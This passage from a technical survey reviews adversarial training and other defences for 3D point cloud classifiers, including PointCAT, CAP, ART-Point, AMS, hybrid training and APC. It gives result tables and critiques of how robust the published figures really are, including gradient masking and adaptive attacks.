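| Version | Clean (%) | Noisy (%) | Targeted PGD (%) | Untargeted PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PointCAT | 87.97 | 67.54 | 24.07 | 67.99 |
| No contrastive loss | 86.63 | 60.22 | 37.80 | 71.43 |
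| No centralising losses | 87.88 | 61.13 | 60.01 | 90.15 |
| No prototypes at all | 87.82 | 64.51 | 61.99 | 91.05 |
| PGD instead of the generator | 87.86 | 62.12 | 53.97 | 78.00 |

Most of the method's protection against PGD comes from the prototypes. When the centralising losses were removed, untargeted PGD succeeded more often than it did against plain adversarial training. Removing the contrastive loss raised the attack's success rate by only 3.4 points over the complete method. The contrastive loss mattered more for clean accuracy, which fell by 1.3 points without it, and for robustness to random noise.

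The generator's benefit is surprising, because a network trained against PGD should do well when tested against PGD. One explanation is that four steps of PGD are too few to find hard examples. Huang and colleagues report that PointCAT with four generator updates also beat plain adversarial training with 8 and 12 PGD steps. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because those baselines lacked PointCAT's other losses. Another possibility is that training with the generator makes the network harder for PGD in particular to attack.

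A further test shows that targeted attacks can be misleading. Optimising the prototypes directly in feature space, instead of through an input cloud, raised the success rate of targeted PGD from 24.07% to 72.57%. The success rate of untargeted PGD rose by less than six points, to 73.82%, and clean accuracy fell by half a point.

### Noise, missing points and lidar scans

Tests with random damage avoid the problem of hidden gradients, since no attacker is searching for a weakness. Most of PointCAT's tests of this kind used CurveNet. The first five rows of the table are for ModelNet40, and the last two are for LiMN20, a dataset the team made by scanning 100 ModelNet40 shapes with a simulated lidar sensor from different angles and distances.

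| Accuracy of CurveNet (%) | Normal | Plain AT | TRADES | PointCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean clouds | 93.80 | 89.26 | 90.84 | 90.84 |
| 4% random noise | 68.88 | 81.20 | 77.76 | 88.01 |
| 8% random noise | 10.66 | 47.49 | 38.74 | 63.98 |
| 70% of points missing | 73.58 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.95 |
| 80% of points missing | 49.59 | 87.32 | 87.48 | 88.25 |
| Lidar scans, standard | 48.60 | 42.00 | 37.20 | 65.00 |
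| Lidar scans, noisy | 32.80 | 34.20 | 31.40 | 52.20 |

PointCAT gained most on noisy clouds, where it beat plain adversarial training by 16.5 percentage points at the higher noise level. This is probably its best-supported advantage. On clouds with missing points, any kind of adversarial training gave almost all of the improvement, and PointCAT added only about one percentage point.

On standard lidar scans, with no attacker and no added sensor noise, plain adversarial training lowered accuracy by 6.6 points and TRADES lowered it by 11.4, both much larger drops than on clean ModelNet40 clouds. PointCAT raised accuracy by 16.4 points. The 1,000 scans show only 100 different shapes, from classes chosen because they are easy to confuse, so a few shapes could shift these figures considerably.

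With PointNet, PointCAT had almost no advantage over plain adversarial training on ModelNet40-C, which contains 15 kinds of damage. The error rate was 25.2%, compared with 25.3% for plain adversarial training and 26.3% with no defence. One possible reason is that the damage includes occlusion and shearing, which have little in common with the small displacements that the generator produces. Another is that PointNet benefits less from PointCAT than CurveNet does, as it did in clean accuracy. Testing CurveNet on ModelNet40-C would distinguish between these explanations.

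### PointACL and training without labels

PointCAT needs a label for every cloud, whereas *PointACL* uses contrastive learning without labels to train its encoder, then fixes the encoder and uses labels only to train one linear layer on top. PointACL's drop in clean accuracy is unusually easy to trace because a single weight controls most of it.

Earlier label-free methods for images, such as RoCL and ACL, searched for perturbations that raise the contrastive loss, which depends on the projected features. But the projector is discarded before the classifier is used, so an attacker targets the features before projection. PointACL therefore moves the input points in the direction that most changes these unprojected features, h. It measures the change with the KL divergence, as TRADES does for class probabilities.

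The contrastive loss then compares four versions of each cloud: two randomly altered ones, the adversarial one, and one with only the points where the surface is most uneven. To find these points, the program estimates the direction perpendicular to the surface twice, from a small neighbourhood and from a larger one, and takes half the difference. On a flat table top the two directions agree, whereas near an edge they don't. For ModelNet40 the program removes the 512 smoothest of 2,048 points. The full loss is

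L = L_contrastive + α · KL(h, h_adv) + β · KL(h_adv, h_uneven)

The tests used PointNet and a seven-step gradient attack with ε = 0.01, only a fifth of the usual limit.

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust, ε = 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no attacks (SimCLR) | 86.33 | 4.03 |
| RoCL | 85.22 | 8.72 |
| ACL | 85.85 | 10.25 |
| PointACL, α = 0, β = 0 | 86.79 | 11.94 |
| PointACL, α = 1, β = 0 | 82.02 | 25.77 |
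| PointACL, α = 1, β = 1 | 80.71 | 27.51 |
| Plain AT with labels | 82.54 | 44.49 |

With both weights at zero, adding adversarial and uneven versions to the contrastive loss raised robust accuracy by 7.9 points and clean accuracy slightly. Setting α to 1 raised robust accuracy by another 13.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. According to the paper, the α term forces the encoder to give clean and attacked clouds similar features, which helps under attack but causes the classifier to make mistakes on clean clouds. In TRADES, β controls the same trade-off through class probabilities instead of features.

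Attacking the unprojected features lowered robust accuracy in RoCL and ACL, to 5.83% and 6.24% respectively. In PointACL without the uneven points, it raised robust accuracy from 8.72% to 24.26% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.62% to 82.28%. The likely reason is that only PointACL has a loss term that keeps the unprojected features stable.

Plain adversarial training with labels beat PointACL by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 17 points in robust accuracy. For a dataset like ModelNet40, where every shape has a label, PointACL's final classifier offers no advantage. Its encoder could still be a useful starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, as in the jigsaw experiments of Sun, Cao and colleagues. The PointACL paper describes this kind of fine-tuning but gives no results for it.

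Pre-training on more shapes changed the balance between clean and robust accuracy. ShapeNetCore has more than 37,000 objects, almost four times as many as ModelNet40's training set. With the encoder pre-trained on ShapeNetCore and only the linear layer trained on ModelNet40, PointACL with α = 10 reached 84.56% clean and 18.96% robust accuracy, compared with 85.49% and 5.39% for SimCLR. Clean accuracy was only 0.9 points lower than SimCLR's, even with ten times the usual weight. But robust accuracy was also 8.6 points lower than after pre-training on ModelNet40 with α = 1. When transferring from ModelNet40 to ShapeNetCore, the same α lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points and raised robust accuracy from 2.13% to 26.12%.

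### CAP's pooling and triplet loss

In *CAP* (2023), Ding, Jiang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples. They argue that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. In their experiments on PointNet, it cut the success rate of one targeted attack to 0.6%, but another still succeeded every time. CAP combines a new pooling layer with a contrastive loss on clean clouds, so it is strictly an alternative to adversarial training. It also tests whether separating the classes is enough to make a network robust.

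The pooling layer learns one vector ω_c for every class. After reducing the number of points, it scores how well the features hᵢ of each remaining point match each class:

αᵢ,c = exp( hᵢ·ω_c/τ ) / Σ_{c′} exp( hᵢ·ω_{c′}/τ )

It then computes a description of the object for each class, ĥ_c = Σᵢ αᵢ,c hᵢ, and merges these descriptions with learned weights. Suppose there are two classes, τ = 1, and a point scores 2 for "chair" and 1 for "desk". The point's features get a weight of 0.73 in the chair description and 0.27 in the desk description. Each point's weights add up to 1 over the classes, so every point counts in at least one description. If the learned merging weights were all equal, the result would be plain sum pooling.

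The contrastive part uses a triplet loss. For a cloud X, another cloud X_s of the same class and a cloud X_t of a different class, it is

max( d(X, X_s) − d(X, X_t) + m, 0 )

where d is the distance between features and m a fixed margin. If a chair is 0.4 from another chair and 1.1 from a table, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.3. Once the table is at least 1.4 away, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer affects training.

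CAP minimises the average loss over all triplets in the batch plus a weighted loss for the worst triplet. Training on the worst triplet alone rarely worked, because the classes are still mixed together early in training. The weight is therefore exp(m − average loss), where m is the margin, so it grows as the average loss falls. With m = 1, the weight is 0.14 when the average loss is 3 and 2.2 when it is 0.2. This makes the learning "dynamic", because training first separates the classes roughly and then focuses on the hardest pairs near the border.

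Clean accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 86.2% to 86.8% for PointNet, from 88.9% to 90.1% for DGCNN and from 86.8% to 87.9% for PointCNN, a convolutional network. On ShapeNet, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points for PointNet, didn't change for DGCNN and rose by 1.5 points for PointCNN. The average success rate of nine targeted attacks on ModelNet40 fell from 70.2% to 2.7% for PointNet, from 65.4% to 3.5% for DGCNN and from 16.7% to 2.0% for PointCNN. After adversarial training with a single-step attack, the corresponding rates were 50.2%, 63.1% and 4.5%.

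Simple preprocessing did nearly as well as CAP against these attacks. DUP-Net, a defence that removes outlying points and then fills in the surface, lowered the average attack success rate to 7.3% for PointNet and 2.1% for DGCNN, and its DGCNN result was better than CAP's. This suggests that many of the attacks were easy to disrupt. The comparison also appears to contain a copying error, since the nine results for another defence, GvG, are identical to those for adversarial training with PGD.

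### CAP's robustness certificate

Ding and colleagues also propose a way to certify that a network is robust against any attack within a budget. They compare the farthest that a perturbation within the budget can move the features of a cloud of class s with the smallest distance in feature space between a cloud of class s and one of class t. If the second distance is much larger than the first, no attack within the budget should be able to make the network classify an s as a t.

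Neither distance can be computed exactly, so the method estimates them from samples. The program adds, deletes and shifts points at random and records how far the features move. It then fits a curve to the largest of these movements, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. In the standard form of that curve, the probability of a movement larger than d is

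P(movement > d) ≈ (v/V) · ( 1 + γ (d − u)/b )^(−1/γ)

V is the number of samples, u is the v-th largest movement, and γ and b describe the fitted tail. The program fits a similar curve to the smallest distances between the two classes and finds the value of d at which both probabilities are equal. This shared probability, ρ(s, t), is the certificate. A certificate near zero means movements large enough to reach class t should be extremely rare.

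For four classes, Ding and colleagues compared ρ with the success rate of a targeted gradient attack on PointNet with CAP. Pairs with a ρ close to zero, such as flower pot and car, had a success rate of zero, while flower pot and vase had a higher ρ and a higher success rate. ρ therefore seems informative for ranking which classes are easy to confuse.

However, ρ is better described as a statistical estimate of the risk from random perturbations than as a certificate of robustness, because random perturbations are a poor guide to those an attacker would choose. For example, suppose a feature adds up all 6,144 coordinates of a cloud of 2,048 points. Random shifts of +0.05 or −0.05 mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by 0.05 × √6,144, or about 4. An attacker who gives all the shifts the same sign changes it by 307, which is 78 standard deviations away and too far for a fit to random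 samples to predict reliably. Networks are more complex than this, but attacks on them succeed for much the same reason, by combining many small changes in a way that random noise almost never would.

### Later tests and variants

*3D-ANC*, which shares four authors with CAP, retested CAP under untargeted attacks. The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40, averaged over five attacks. Plain adversarial training here means fine-tuning a normally trained network on a mixture of clean clouds and clouds produced by one iterative gradient attack.

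| Network | No defence (%) | Plain AT (%) | CAP (%) | 3D-ANC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 39.5 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 78.8 |
| DGCNN | 27.2 | 28.6 | 38.2 | 80.9 |
| PCT | 47.5 | 41.4 | 45.3 | 77.3 |

CAP's near-perfect results did not carry over. It improved PointNet's average by less than four points and lowered PCT's by two. In CAP's own tests, the targeted form of the same type of iterative gradient attack succeeded on only 2.5% of objects with PointNet and 2.2% with DGCNN. In the untargeted tests, accuracy under the attack was 25.5% with PointNet and 2.0% with DGCNN. The attack settings may differ, but as with LBGAT, low targeted success rates did not mean high accuracy. CAP did better against four attacks that preserve the object's shape, where PointNet averaged 40.6%, compared with 24.7% with no defence and 11.6% with plain adversarial training. CAP also raised PointNet's classification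 time from 0.3 to 4.4 milliseconds per cloud.

The newer method keeps the aim of separating classes but fixes their directions in advance. It replaces the last layer with one vector for each class, arranged so that every pair has the same angle and the vectors are as far apart as possible. With 40 classes, the cosine similarity between any two is −1/39. Training pulls each cloud's features towards the vector of its class. A further loss, which resembles a triplet loss with class averages in place of individual clouds, is

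−cos(h, average of the correct class) + cos(h, average of the nearest wrong class)

The vectors can rotate together during training, but the angles between them stay fixed. Like CAP, the method uses no adversarial examples. It raised clean accuracy on ModelNet40 by 0.9 points for PointNet, 2.0 for DGCNN and 1.4 for PCT, but on ShapeNet it lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points for PointNet and 1.5 for PCT.

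The gains under attack are large enough to warrant scrutiny. On PointNet, the fixed layer alone accounted for 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained, and accuracy under the iterative gradient attack rose from 1.6% to 78.5%. Changing only the last layer and its loss may have separated the features much better, or it may have left the standard attacks without useful gradients from the class scores. The results also varied by attack. DGCNN kept 84.3% accuracy under the iterative gradient attack but only 28.4% under a shape-preserving one, where a method that trains on mixtures of two clouds kept 41.9%. *3D-ANC* doesn't report an attack designed against its fixed layer, and it removes outlying points before classification, which an attacker would also have to work around.

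The prompt-based method of Gu and colleagues also uses contrastive learning, but it pairs features from different models instead of features from the same class. For a chair, for example, the loss pulls the 3D model's features towards those that a teacher (an image, text or second 3D model) produces for the same chair, and pushes them away from the features of other clouds in the batch. The loss skips any cloud for which the teacher doesn't rank the correct class among its top few predictions, so that the 3D model doesn't learn obvious mistakes. The method also learns how much weight to give each of the three teachers, and gives less to a teacher whose loss stays high.

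## Benchmarks with several kinds of attack

Most of the methods described so far train networks on shifted points, so their inner attack never produces a cloud with 100 extra points or 200 missing ones. It also leaves out most rotated clouds, because turning an object by three degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by about 0.05, the entire usual budget. A quarter turn moves it by 1.41. A network can therefore withstand every shift within the budget and still fail against an attacker who changes the cloud in another way.

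Training on one kind of attack may still give some protection against others. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification Models*, trained networks on one kind of attack at a time and tested them on several. Training PointNet on shifted points, rather than normally, raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 85.4% under a shifting attack and from 47% to about 86% under two adding attacks. But when the attacker deleted 200 points, accuracy was only 45.4%, compared with 41.9% after normal training. DGCNN gained even less against deletion, 0.8 points.

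The difference makes sense because attacks that add points usually start from copies of existing ones, so the result looks much like a cloud in which some points have shifted. Deletion attacks remove points that help identify the object, such as those that distinguish a chair's back.

### Training on worst-case rotations

Rotation needs its own inner attack. Wang, Yang and Tao (2022), in *ART-Point*, replaced the perturbation in the usual training problem with a rotation R:

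min over θ of E[ max over R of L(Rx, y; θ) ]

R can be any rotation about the origin, so the attacker chooses three angles instead of 3,072 coordinate changes. The gradient for each angle follows from the gradients for the coordinates. For a rotation by φ about the vertical axis, with point i at (aᵢ, bᵢ, cᵢ), it is

∂L/∂φ = Σᵢ ( aᵢ · ∂L/∂bᵢ − bᵢ · ∂L/∂aᵢ )

A small turn moves a point at (1, 0, 0) only in the second direction, so only ∂L/∂b matters for that point. The attack starts from a random orientation, computes the gradient for all three angles, and turns the cloud by 0.01 radians about the axis with the largest gradient. It takes ten such steps, which add up to less than six degrees, so it finds a bad angle near its starting point that may not be the worst overall. The steps still raised the average loss on rotated clouds from 5.1 for random rotations to 13.5.

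When the team trained directly on the attacked clouds, the networks overfitted to them. The team therefore saved the rotation angles the attack had found in a "rotation pool", sorted by class. During training, a chair, for example, was given a rotation that the attack had found for some chair, because such a rotation usually raises the loss for other chairs too. The team filled the pool once, by attacking trained versions of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and then trained the target network on rotations from the pool without running a new attack at every update.

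The table compares networks trained on random rotations with networks trained by ART-Point, in that order, on ModelNet40.

| Network | Original orientation (%) | Random rotation (%) | Rotation attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.7 → 85.5 | 74.4 → 84.3 | 55.6 → 85.6 |
| PointNet++ | 82.3 → 88.6 | 80.1 → 87.5 | 58.9 → 90.1 |
| DGCNN | 87.6 → 91.3 | 85.7 → 90.5 | 65.6 → 91.5 |

Wang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for networks trained without rotations, so the baselines here come from other papers and the differences are rough estimates. Against published figures of 89.2% for PointNet, 90.7% for PointNet++ and 92.9% for DGCNN, ART-Point lowers clean accuracy by 3.7, 2.1 and 1.6 points, while random rotations lower it by 12.5, 8.4 and 5.3. The range of angles also affects accuracy, much as ε does for shifted points. PointNet reached 87.2% when the team limited each angle to 45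 degrees either way, compared with 84.3% for the full range.

The accuracy under attack is implausibly high, because all three networks did better on attacked clouds than on randomly rotated ones, even though the attack starts from a random rotation and then looks for a worse one. The pool may be the cause. It assigns rotations by class, so a network can learn to associate a certain pose with chairs, and the test attack, which also uses the correct label, may produce the same poses. In a separate test in the paper, the attack succeeded 12.8%, 7.9% and 6.6% of the time. If these rates cover only objects that the networks classified correctly in their original orientation, accuracy under attack would be about 75%, 82% and 85%.

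The results on random rotations are more reliable because those rotations don't depend on the label. On them, DGCNN with ART-Point scored 90.5%, practically the same as the 90.2% for VN-DGCNN, a version whose design makes its answer independent of orientation. ART-Point's main advantage is that it works with an unmodified network, but it gives no guarantee for orientations that the training missed. The paper reports no tests in which an attacker both rotates the cloud and shifts its points.

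### A mixture that changes during training

Li and colleagues tried to cover shifting and dropping in the same training run without losing clean accuracy. Their method, AMS (adaptive augmentation with adversarial and mix-up samples), decides for each batch whether the network needs more practice against attacks:

1. The program makes a shifted version of each cloud, using ten gradient steps with ε = 0.02, and another version without 100 of its most influential points.
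2. It makes mixed clouds by combining points from two objects, and mixes their labels in the same way. A cloud that is 70% chair and 30% lamp has the label "70% chair, 30% lamp".
3. It measures the network's current accuracy on the clean, shifted and dropped clouds.
4. It checks whether min(acc_shifted, acc_dropped) > T · acc_clean, where acc_clean is the average clean accuracy so far in this round of training. If so, it trains on the clean and mixed clouds. If not, it trains on the clean, shifted and dropped ones.

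Suppose T = 0.5 and clean accuracy has averaged 88%, so the threshold is 44%. If the network correctly classifies 60% of the clouds with shifted points but only 40% of those with dropped points, it trains on attacks. Once it reaches 50% on the clouds with dropped points, the program switches to mixed clouds, which are meant to improve general accuracy. The team left out attacks that add points because they take too long to compute.

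In the table, the adding column is the average of two attacks that each insert 512 points. The dropping attack deletes 200.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | Shifting (%) | Adding (%) | Dropping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | normal | 88.8 | 55.6 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| | mixed clouds | 90.8 | 82.6 | 72.9 | 63.1 |
| | shifted clouds | 88.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 45.4 |
| | dropped clouds | 87.4 | 79.8 | 75.3 | 67.4 |
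| | AMS, T = 0.5 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 49.0 |
| DGCNN | normal | 91.0 | 46.1 | 51.4 | 65.9 |
| | mixed clouds | 91.9 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| | shifted clouds | 91.3 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| | dropped clouds | 91.8 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 84.7 |
| | AMS, T = 0.5 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 84.7 | 75.4 |

AMS had the best results against shifting and adding on both networks, and its clean accuracy was higher than after normal training. The mixed clouds probably account for much of the gain in clean accuracy, since on their own they raised PointNet's by 2.1 points. There was also little lost accuracy to recover, because training on shifted clouds with ε = 0.02 lowered PointNet's clean accuracy by only 0.5 points and didn't lower DGCNN's.

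AMS was much weaker against dropping than training on dropped clouds, and on PointNet it was also 14 points worse than training on mixed clouds alone. The switching rule may be partly responsible, because with T = 0.5 AMS stops training on attacks once the network does half as well on them as on clean clouds. Raising T to 0.7 improved PointNet's accuracy under dropping to 51.3% but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.6%, while T = 0.3 gave 46.0% and 89.7%. Raising T therefore trades clean accuracy for robustness to dropping, though over a narrow range. The main comparison doesn't include a network trained on the same kinds of clouds in fixed proportions, so it can't show how much the adaptive switching contributes.

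The attacks were also fairly weak. The shifting attack, with 100 iterations, left the normally trained PointNet with 55.6% accuracy, while the same type of attack with 500 iterations left an undefended PointNet with 0.0% in the tests for *APC*.

### Hybrid training and the 2023 leaderboard

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, by Ji, Wang and colleagues, compares defences on a larger scale, with eleven attacks and eight networks. The attacker can't see the network under test, so the team generated every attack on a surrogate PointNet trained with different settings and tested the resulting clouds on all eight networks. One attack adds 100 points, one deletes 200, and nine shift points by up to 0.16 per coordinate, about three times the usual limit.

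The team's own training method, hybrid training, divides the shapes of each class equally among several attacks. With three attacks and about 900 chairs, 300 chairs get 200 extra points each, another 300 lose 300 points each, and PGD shifts the points of the last 300 by up to 0.20. The method then adds the altered chairs to the original training set. Judging from the description, it generates them only once, unlike ordinary adversarial training. If so, the network could learn to handle these altered clouds but remain vulnerable to new ones.

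The leaderboard's hybrid-training rows for four of the eight networks (PCT, CurveNet, RPC and GDANet) probably contain results for the wrong defence. Under two of the attacks, KNN and AdvPC, the results are identical to those of *IF-Defense* (2020), which rebuilds the object's surface before classification. For RPC, a third entry also matches. Accuracy under PGD in these rows is 39% to 54%, close to the IF-Defense results on three of the four networks, whereas the other four networks reach 77% to 81% with hybrid training. Only the results for those other four networks are therefore usable as evidence.

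The next table covers those four. Each cell gives the results without a defence, with hybrid training, and with a combined defence that removes outlying points, rebuilds the surface and uses a hybrid-trained network.

| Network | Clean (%) | Average over eleven attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6 / 88.6 / 87.4 | 58.2 / 74.1 / 82.4 |
| PointNet++ | 89.3 / 89.8 / 88.7 | 59.4 / 78.2 / 83.6 |
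| DGCNN | 89.4 / 89.5 / 88.0 | 67.9 / 81.1 / 83.7 |
| PointConv | 88.7 / 90.2 / 87.1 | 63.3 / 78.0 / 83.1 |

Hybrid training didn't reduce clean accuracy on any of the four networks. PointNet's rose from 87.64% to 88.57%, or about 23 more test objects classified correctly, and PointConv's rose by 1.5 points. Since the team trained the undefended networks without data augmentation, the altered clouds may have helped simply by making the training set larger and more varied. The combined defence lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, probably because its first two steps also change clean clouds.

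The gains under attack were uneven. On PointNet, accuracy under the three kinds of attack used in training rose from 34.3% to 80.2% for PGD, from 59.6% to 77.6% for dropping and from 71.8% to 83.4% for adding. Accuracy stayed much lower under some of the other attacks, even though they also shift points within the same limit. It rose only from 45.4% to 50.3% under L3A, which uses a search designed to avoid getting stuck at poor solutions, and from 31.4% to 53.1% under SIA, which slides points along the surface. A second table in the paper gives 76.26% for hybrid training under SIA, but this exactly matches the leaderboard's figure for the combined defence, so it is probably a copying error.

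The averages also include attacks that barely transfer from the surrogate. Perturb, a shifting attack, lowered the undefended PointNet's accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, leaving almost nothing for a defence to improve. PGD transferred best, perhaps partly because it acts as heavy noise here. It left the undefended PointNet with 34.3% accuracy and PointConv with only 9.8%, even though it targets a PointNet. Its shifts of up to 0.16 are larger than the usual gap between neighbouring points, so they scramble the neighbourhoods on which PointConv depends.

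On the same four networks, hybrid training averaged 77.8% under attack, only one point more than the 76.8% for IF-Defense alone, which needs no adversarial examples. The main leaderboard has no results for plain adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether training on several kinds of attack works better than training on one.

*IF-Defense* uses the term "hybrid training" differently, to mean training classifiers on both original and reconstructed clouds, without adversarial examples. The team did this because its surface reconstruction lowered accuracy on clean clouds by up to 5%.

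### A network that undoes the perturbation

*APC*, the 2026 study by Jung, Kim and colleagues, directly compares plain adversarial training with hybrid training. It also proposes a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged. A small network, Adversarial Point Counterattack, uses each point's neighbours and a pooled description of the whole cloud to compute a displacement for every point. Adding these displacements to the attacked cloud should move its points back to their original positions.

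The program trains this purifying network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_class + α · L_geo + β · L_sem

L_class is the cross-entropy of the fixed classifier on the purified cloud. The other two parts are consistency losses. The geometric one compares the purified cloud x̃, which has n points, with the clean cloud x:

L_geo = (1/n) Σ_{p′ in x̃} min_{p in x} ‖p′ − p‖²

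If an attack has shifted a point by 0.05 in each coordinate and the original position is still the nearest clean point, the point contributes 0.0075 to the sum. Moving it back by 0.04 in each coordinate reduces this to 0.0003. But the loss measures only the distance from each purified point to its nearest clean point, so it could be zero even if the purified cloud covered just one leg of a chair.

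The semantic loss helps to prevent this by comparing the classifier's d pooled features for the two clouds:

L_sem = (1/d) Σⱼ ( f(x̃)ⱼ − f(x)ⱼ )²

For PointNet on ModelNet40, α and β are both 5. Training with L_class alone gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 83.6% average accuracy under attack. Adding only the geometric loss raised these to 85.7% and 84.0%, adding only the semantic loss raised them to 86.5% and 84.6%, and adding both raised them to 86.6% and 84.7%. Most of the improvement comes from the semantic loss, but the classification loss alone provides nearly all of the robustness. Leaving clean clouds out of training lowered clean accuracy by 1 point and accuracy under attack by 0.2 points.

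### Plain and hybrid training compared

Plain adversarial training in this study uses clean clouds and PGD examples. On ModelNet40, both hybrid training and APC use clean clouds and three attacks: KNN, which keeps shifted points close to their neighbours; HiT, which hides its changes in geometrically complex areas; and dropping. The table gives clean accuracy, then average accuracy under attack. The average covers eleven attacks on ModelNet40 and seven on ScanObjectNN, which lacks the surface directions that the other four need. The ScanObjectNN results are for the easiest variant, whose objects have no background.

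| Dataset and network | No defence (%) | Plain AT (%) | Hybrid training (%) | APC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, PointNet | 87.6 / 6.0 | 85.9 / 76.1 | 86.6 / 80.1 | 86.6 / 84.7 |
| ModelNet40, PointNet++ | 89.1 / 41.4 | 88.5 / 78.5 | 88.9 / 83.3 | 87.8 / 84.9 |
| ModelNet40, DGCNN | 90.1 / 14.6 | 88.8 / 77.6 | 88.2 / 76.7 | 87.4 / 83.4 |
| ScanObjectNN, PointNet | 80.4 / 9.4 | 79.3 / 72.9 | 79.1 / 70.3 | 80.6 / 76.1 |
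| ScanObjectNN, PointNet++ | 86.5 / 43.7 | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.8 / 75.8 | 86.4 / 82.9 |
| ScanObjectNN, DGCNN | 87.4 / 17.4 | 87.3 / 79.3 | 85.7 / 79.4 | 87.8 / 81.9 |

On ModelNet40 with PointNet, hybrid training preserved 0.7 points more clean accuracy than plain adversarial training, and its average accuracy under attack was 4.0 points higher. Nearly nine tenths of the gain under attack came from the three attacks used in its training. Accuracy was 79.6% under KNN, 62.5% under HiT and 75.5% under dropping, compared with 68.4%, 51.6% and 59.1% for plain adversarial training. On the other eight attacks, hybrid training averaged 82.9% and plain adversarial training 82.3%. With PointNet++, hybrid training also helped against some attacks not used in training, raising accuracy under AdvPC from 71.4% to 82.7%.

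With DGCNN, hybrid training reached 52.1% under KNN, 72.9% under HiT and 68.9% under dropping. Plain adversarial training, which used none of these attacks, did almost as well, with 51.9%, 72.8% and 67.4%. Either training on these attacks added little robustness to them, or something went wrong in the experiment.

For ScanObjectNN, the team changed the training attacks to Perturb, PGD and dropping. Hybrid training then scored lower than plain adversarial training, by 2.6 points on PointNet and 2.7 on PointNet++. It did slightly better against dropping but much worse against the attack that adds clusters of points, where PointNet's accuracy was 66.4% with hybrid training and 75.2% with plain adversarial training, and PointNet++'s was 65.5% and 76.4%. One possible reason is that training on clouds with dropped points makes a network rely on fewer points, which could give a few adversarial points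 more influence.

Across the six comparisons on the two harder variants of ScanObjectNN, hybrid training did better in three and plain adversarial training in the other three, all by 1.2 points or less. Training on several kinds of attack therefore has no consistent advantage on real scans. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by about one point on PointNet and PointNet++. On DGCNN, plain adversarial training lowered it by 0.1 points and hybrid training by 1.7.

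### How much APC adds

APC had the highest average accuracy under attack in all six rows of the table. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the undefended network's in two of three cases on ScanObjectNN, but 1.0 to 2.7 points lower on ModelNet40. Most of this loss seems to come from a preparatory step that removes points unusually far from their neighbours before the cloud reaches APC. That step alone lowers clean accuracy on ModelNet40 to 86.3% for PointNet, 88.1% for PointNet++ and 87.5% for DGCNN, almost the same as with APC.

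APC also benefits from outlier removal, which the two training methods don't use. Without it, APC's average under attack with PointNet was 83.9% on ModelNet40, still well above hybrid training. On ScanObjectNN it was 73.2%, only 0.3 points above plain adversarial training. When the team added the same outlier removal to hybrid training, its ScanObjectNN average rose from 70.3% to 72.9%, about the same as plain adversarial training's 72.8%.

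APC can protect a classifier other than the one it was trained with. A version trained with PointNet gave DGCNN 81.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 83.4% for a version trained with DGCNN. A version trained with DGCNN gave PointNet 77.2%, which is below the 80.6% that IF-Defense achieved with PointNet. APC is much faster, though, taking 0.002 seconds per cloud compared with 3.2 for IF-Defense.

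The study calls its attacks white-box, but it describes no attack that takes APC into account. The retrained networks' scores also look too high for attacks aimed directly at them. PointNet with plain adversarial training scored 86.0% under Perturb and 85.9% on clean clouds, which suggests that the attack targeted the undefended network. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the defences handle ready-made attacks than of how they handle an attacker who knows the defence.

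The team also varied the number of training attacks for APC with PointNet, keeping the total amount of training data the same. The results for one and two attacks are each averages over all three possible choices.

| Training attacks | ModelNet40, clean / attacked (%) | ScanObjectNN, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.6 / 75.5 | 80.0 / 73.5 |
| 2 | 87.1 / 82.2 | 79.8 / 74.5 |
| 3 | 86.6 / 84.7 | 80.6 / 76.1 |

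Training APC on more kinds of attack raised its accuracy under attack without lowering its clean accuracy. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the test then includes three attacks used in training instead of one. But APC trained on three attacks also averaged 85.3% on the eight ModelNet40 attacks left out of its training, whereas versions trained on a single attack averaged 74.8% on the attacks left out of theirs. The two averages cover different attacks, and the single-attack average includes KNN, HiT and dropping, which are among the hardest for PointNet. The gain on ScanObjectNN was much smaller, at 2.6 points.

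## Adaptive attacks, certificates and why reported figures differ

A real attacker can study a defence before choosing how to attack it, but many experiments reuse attacks designed for undefended networks. A defence may score well in these experiments only because the attack was badly suited to it. This problem also affects adversarial training and explains much of the disagreement between published figures.

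### Hidden gradients

PGD moves each coordinate in a direction computed from the gradient. Some defences remove or distort the gradient without making the network more robust, which is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation.

Suppose a designer rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change rarely alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no information about how to change the input. Accuracy under PGD then stays close to clean accuracy. But an attacker who moves a coordinate from 0.14 to 0.16 changes the rounded value from 0.1 to 0.2, a shift five times as large.

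An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily work around it by treating the rounded coordinates as if they were the original ones when calculating the gradient, which restores a usable direction. An attack that accounts for the defence in this way is called adaptive.

### The failure of DUP-Net

Sun, Koenig and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against two defences that don't use adversarial training. One was DUP-Net, which processes a cloud before an ordinary PointNet classifies it. DUP-Net first measures each point's average distance to its two nearest neighbours and deletes points whose average distance is unusually large. An upsampling network then fills in the surface with new points.

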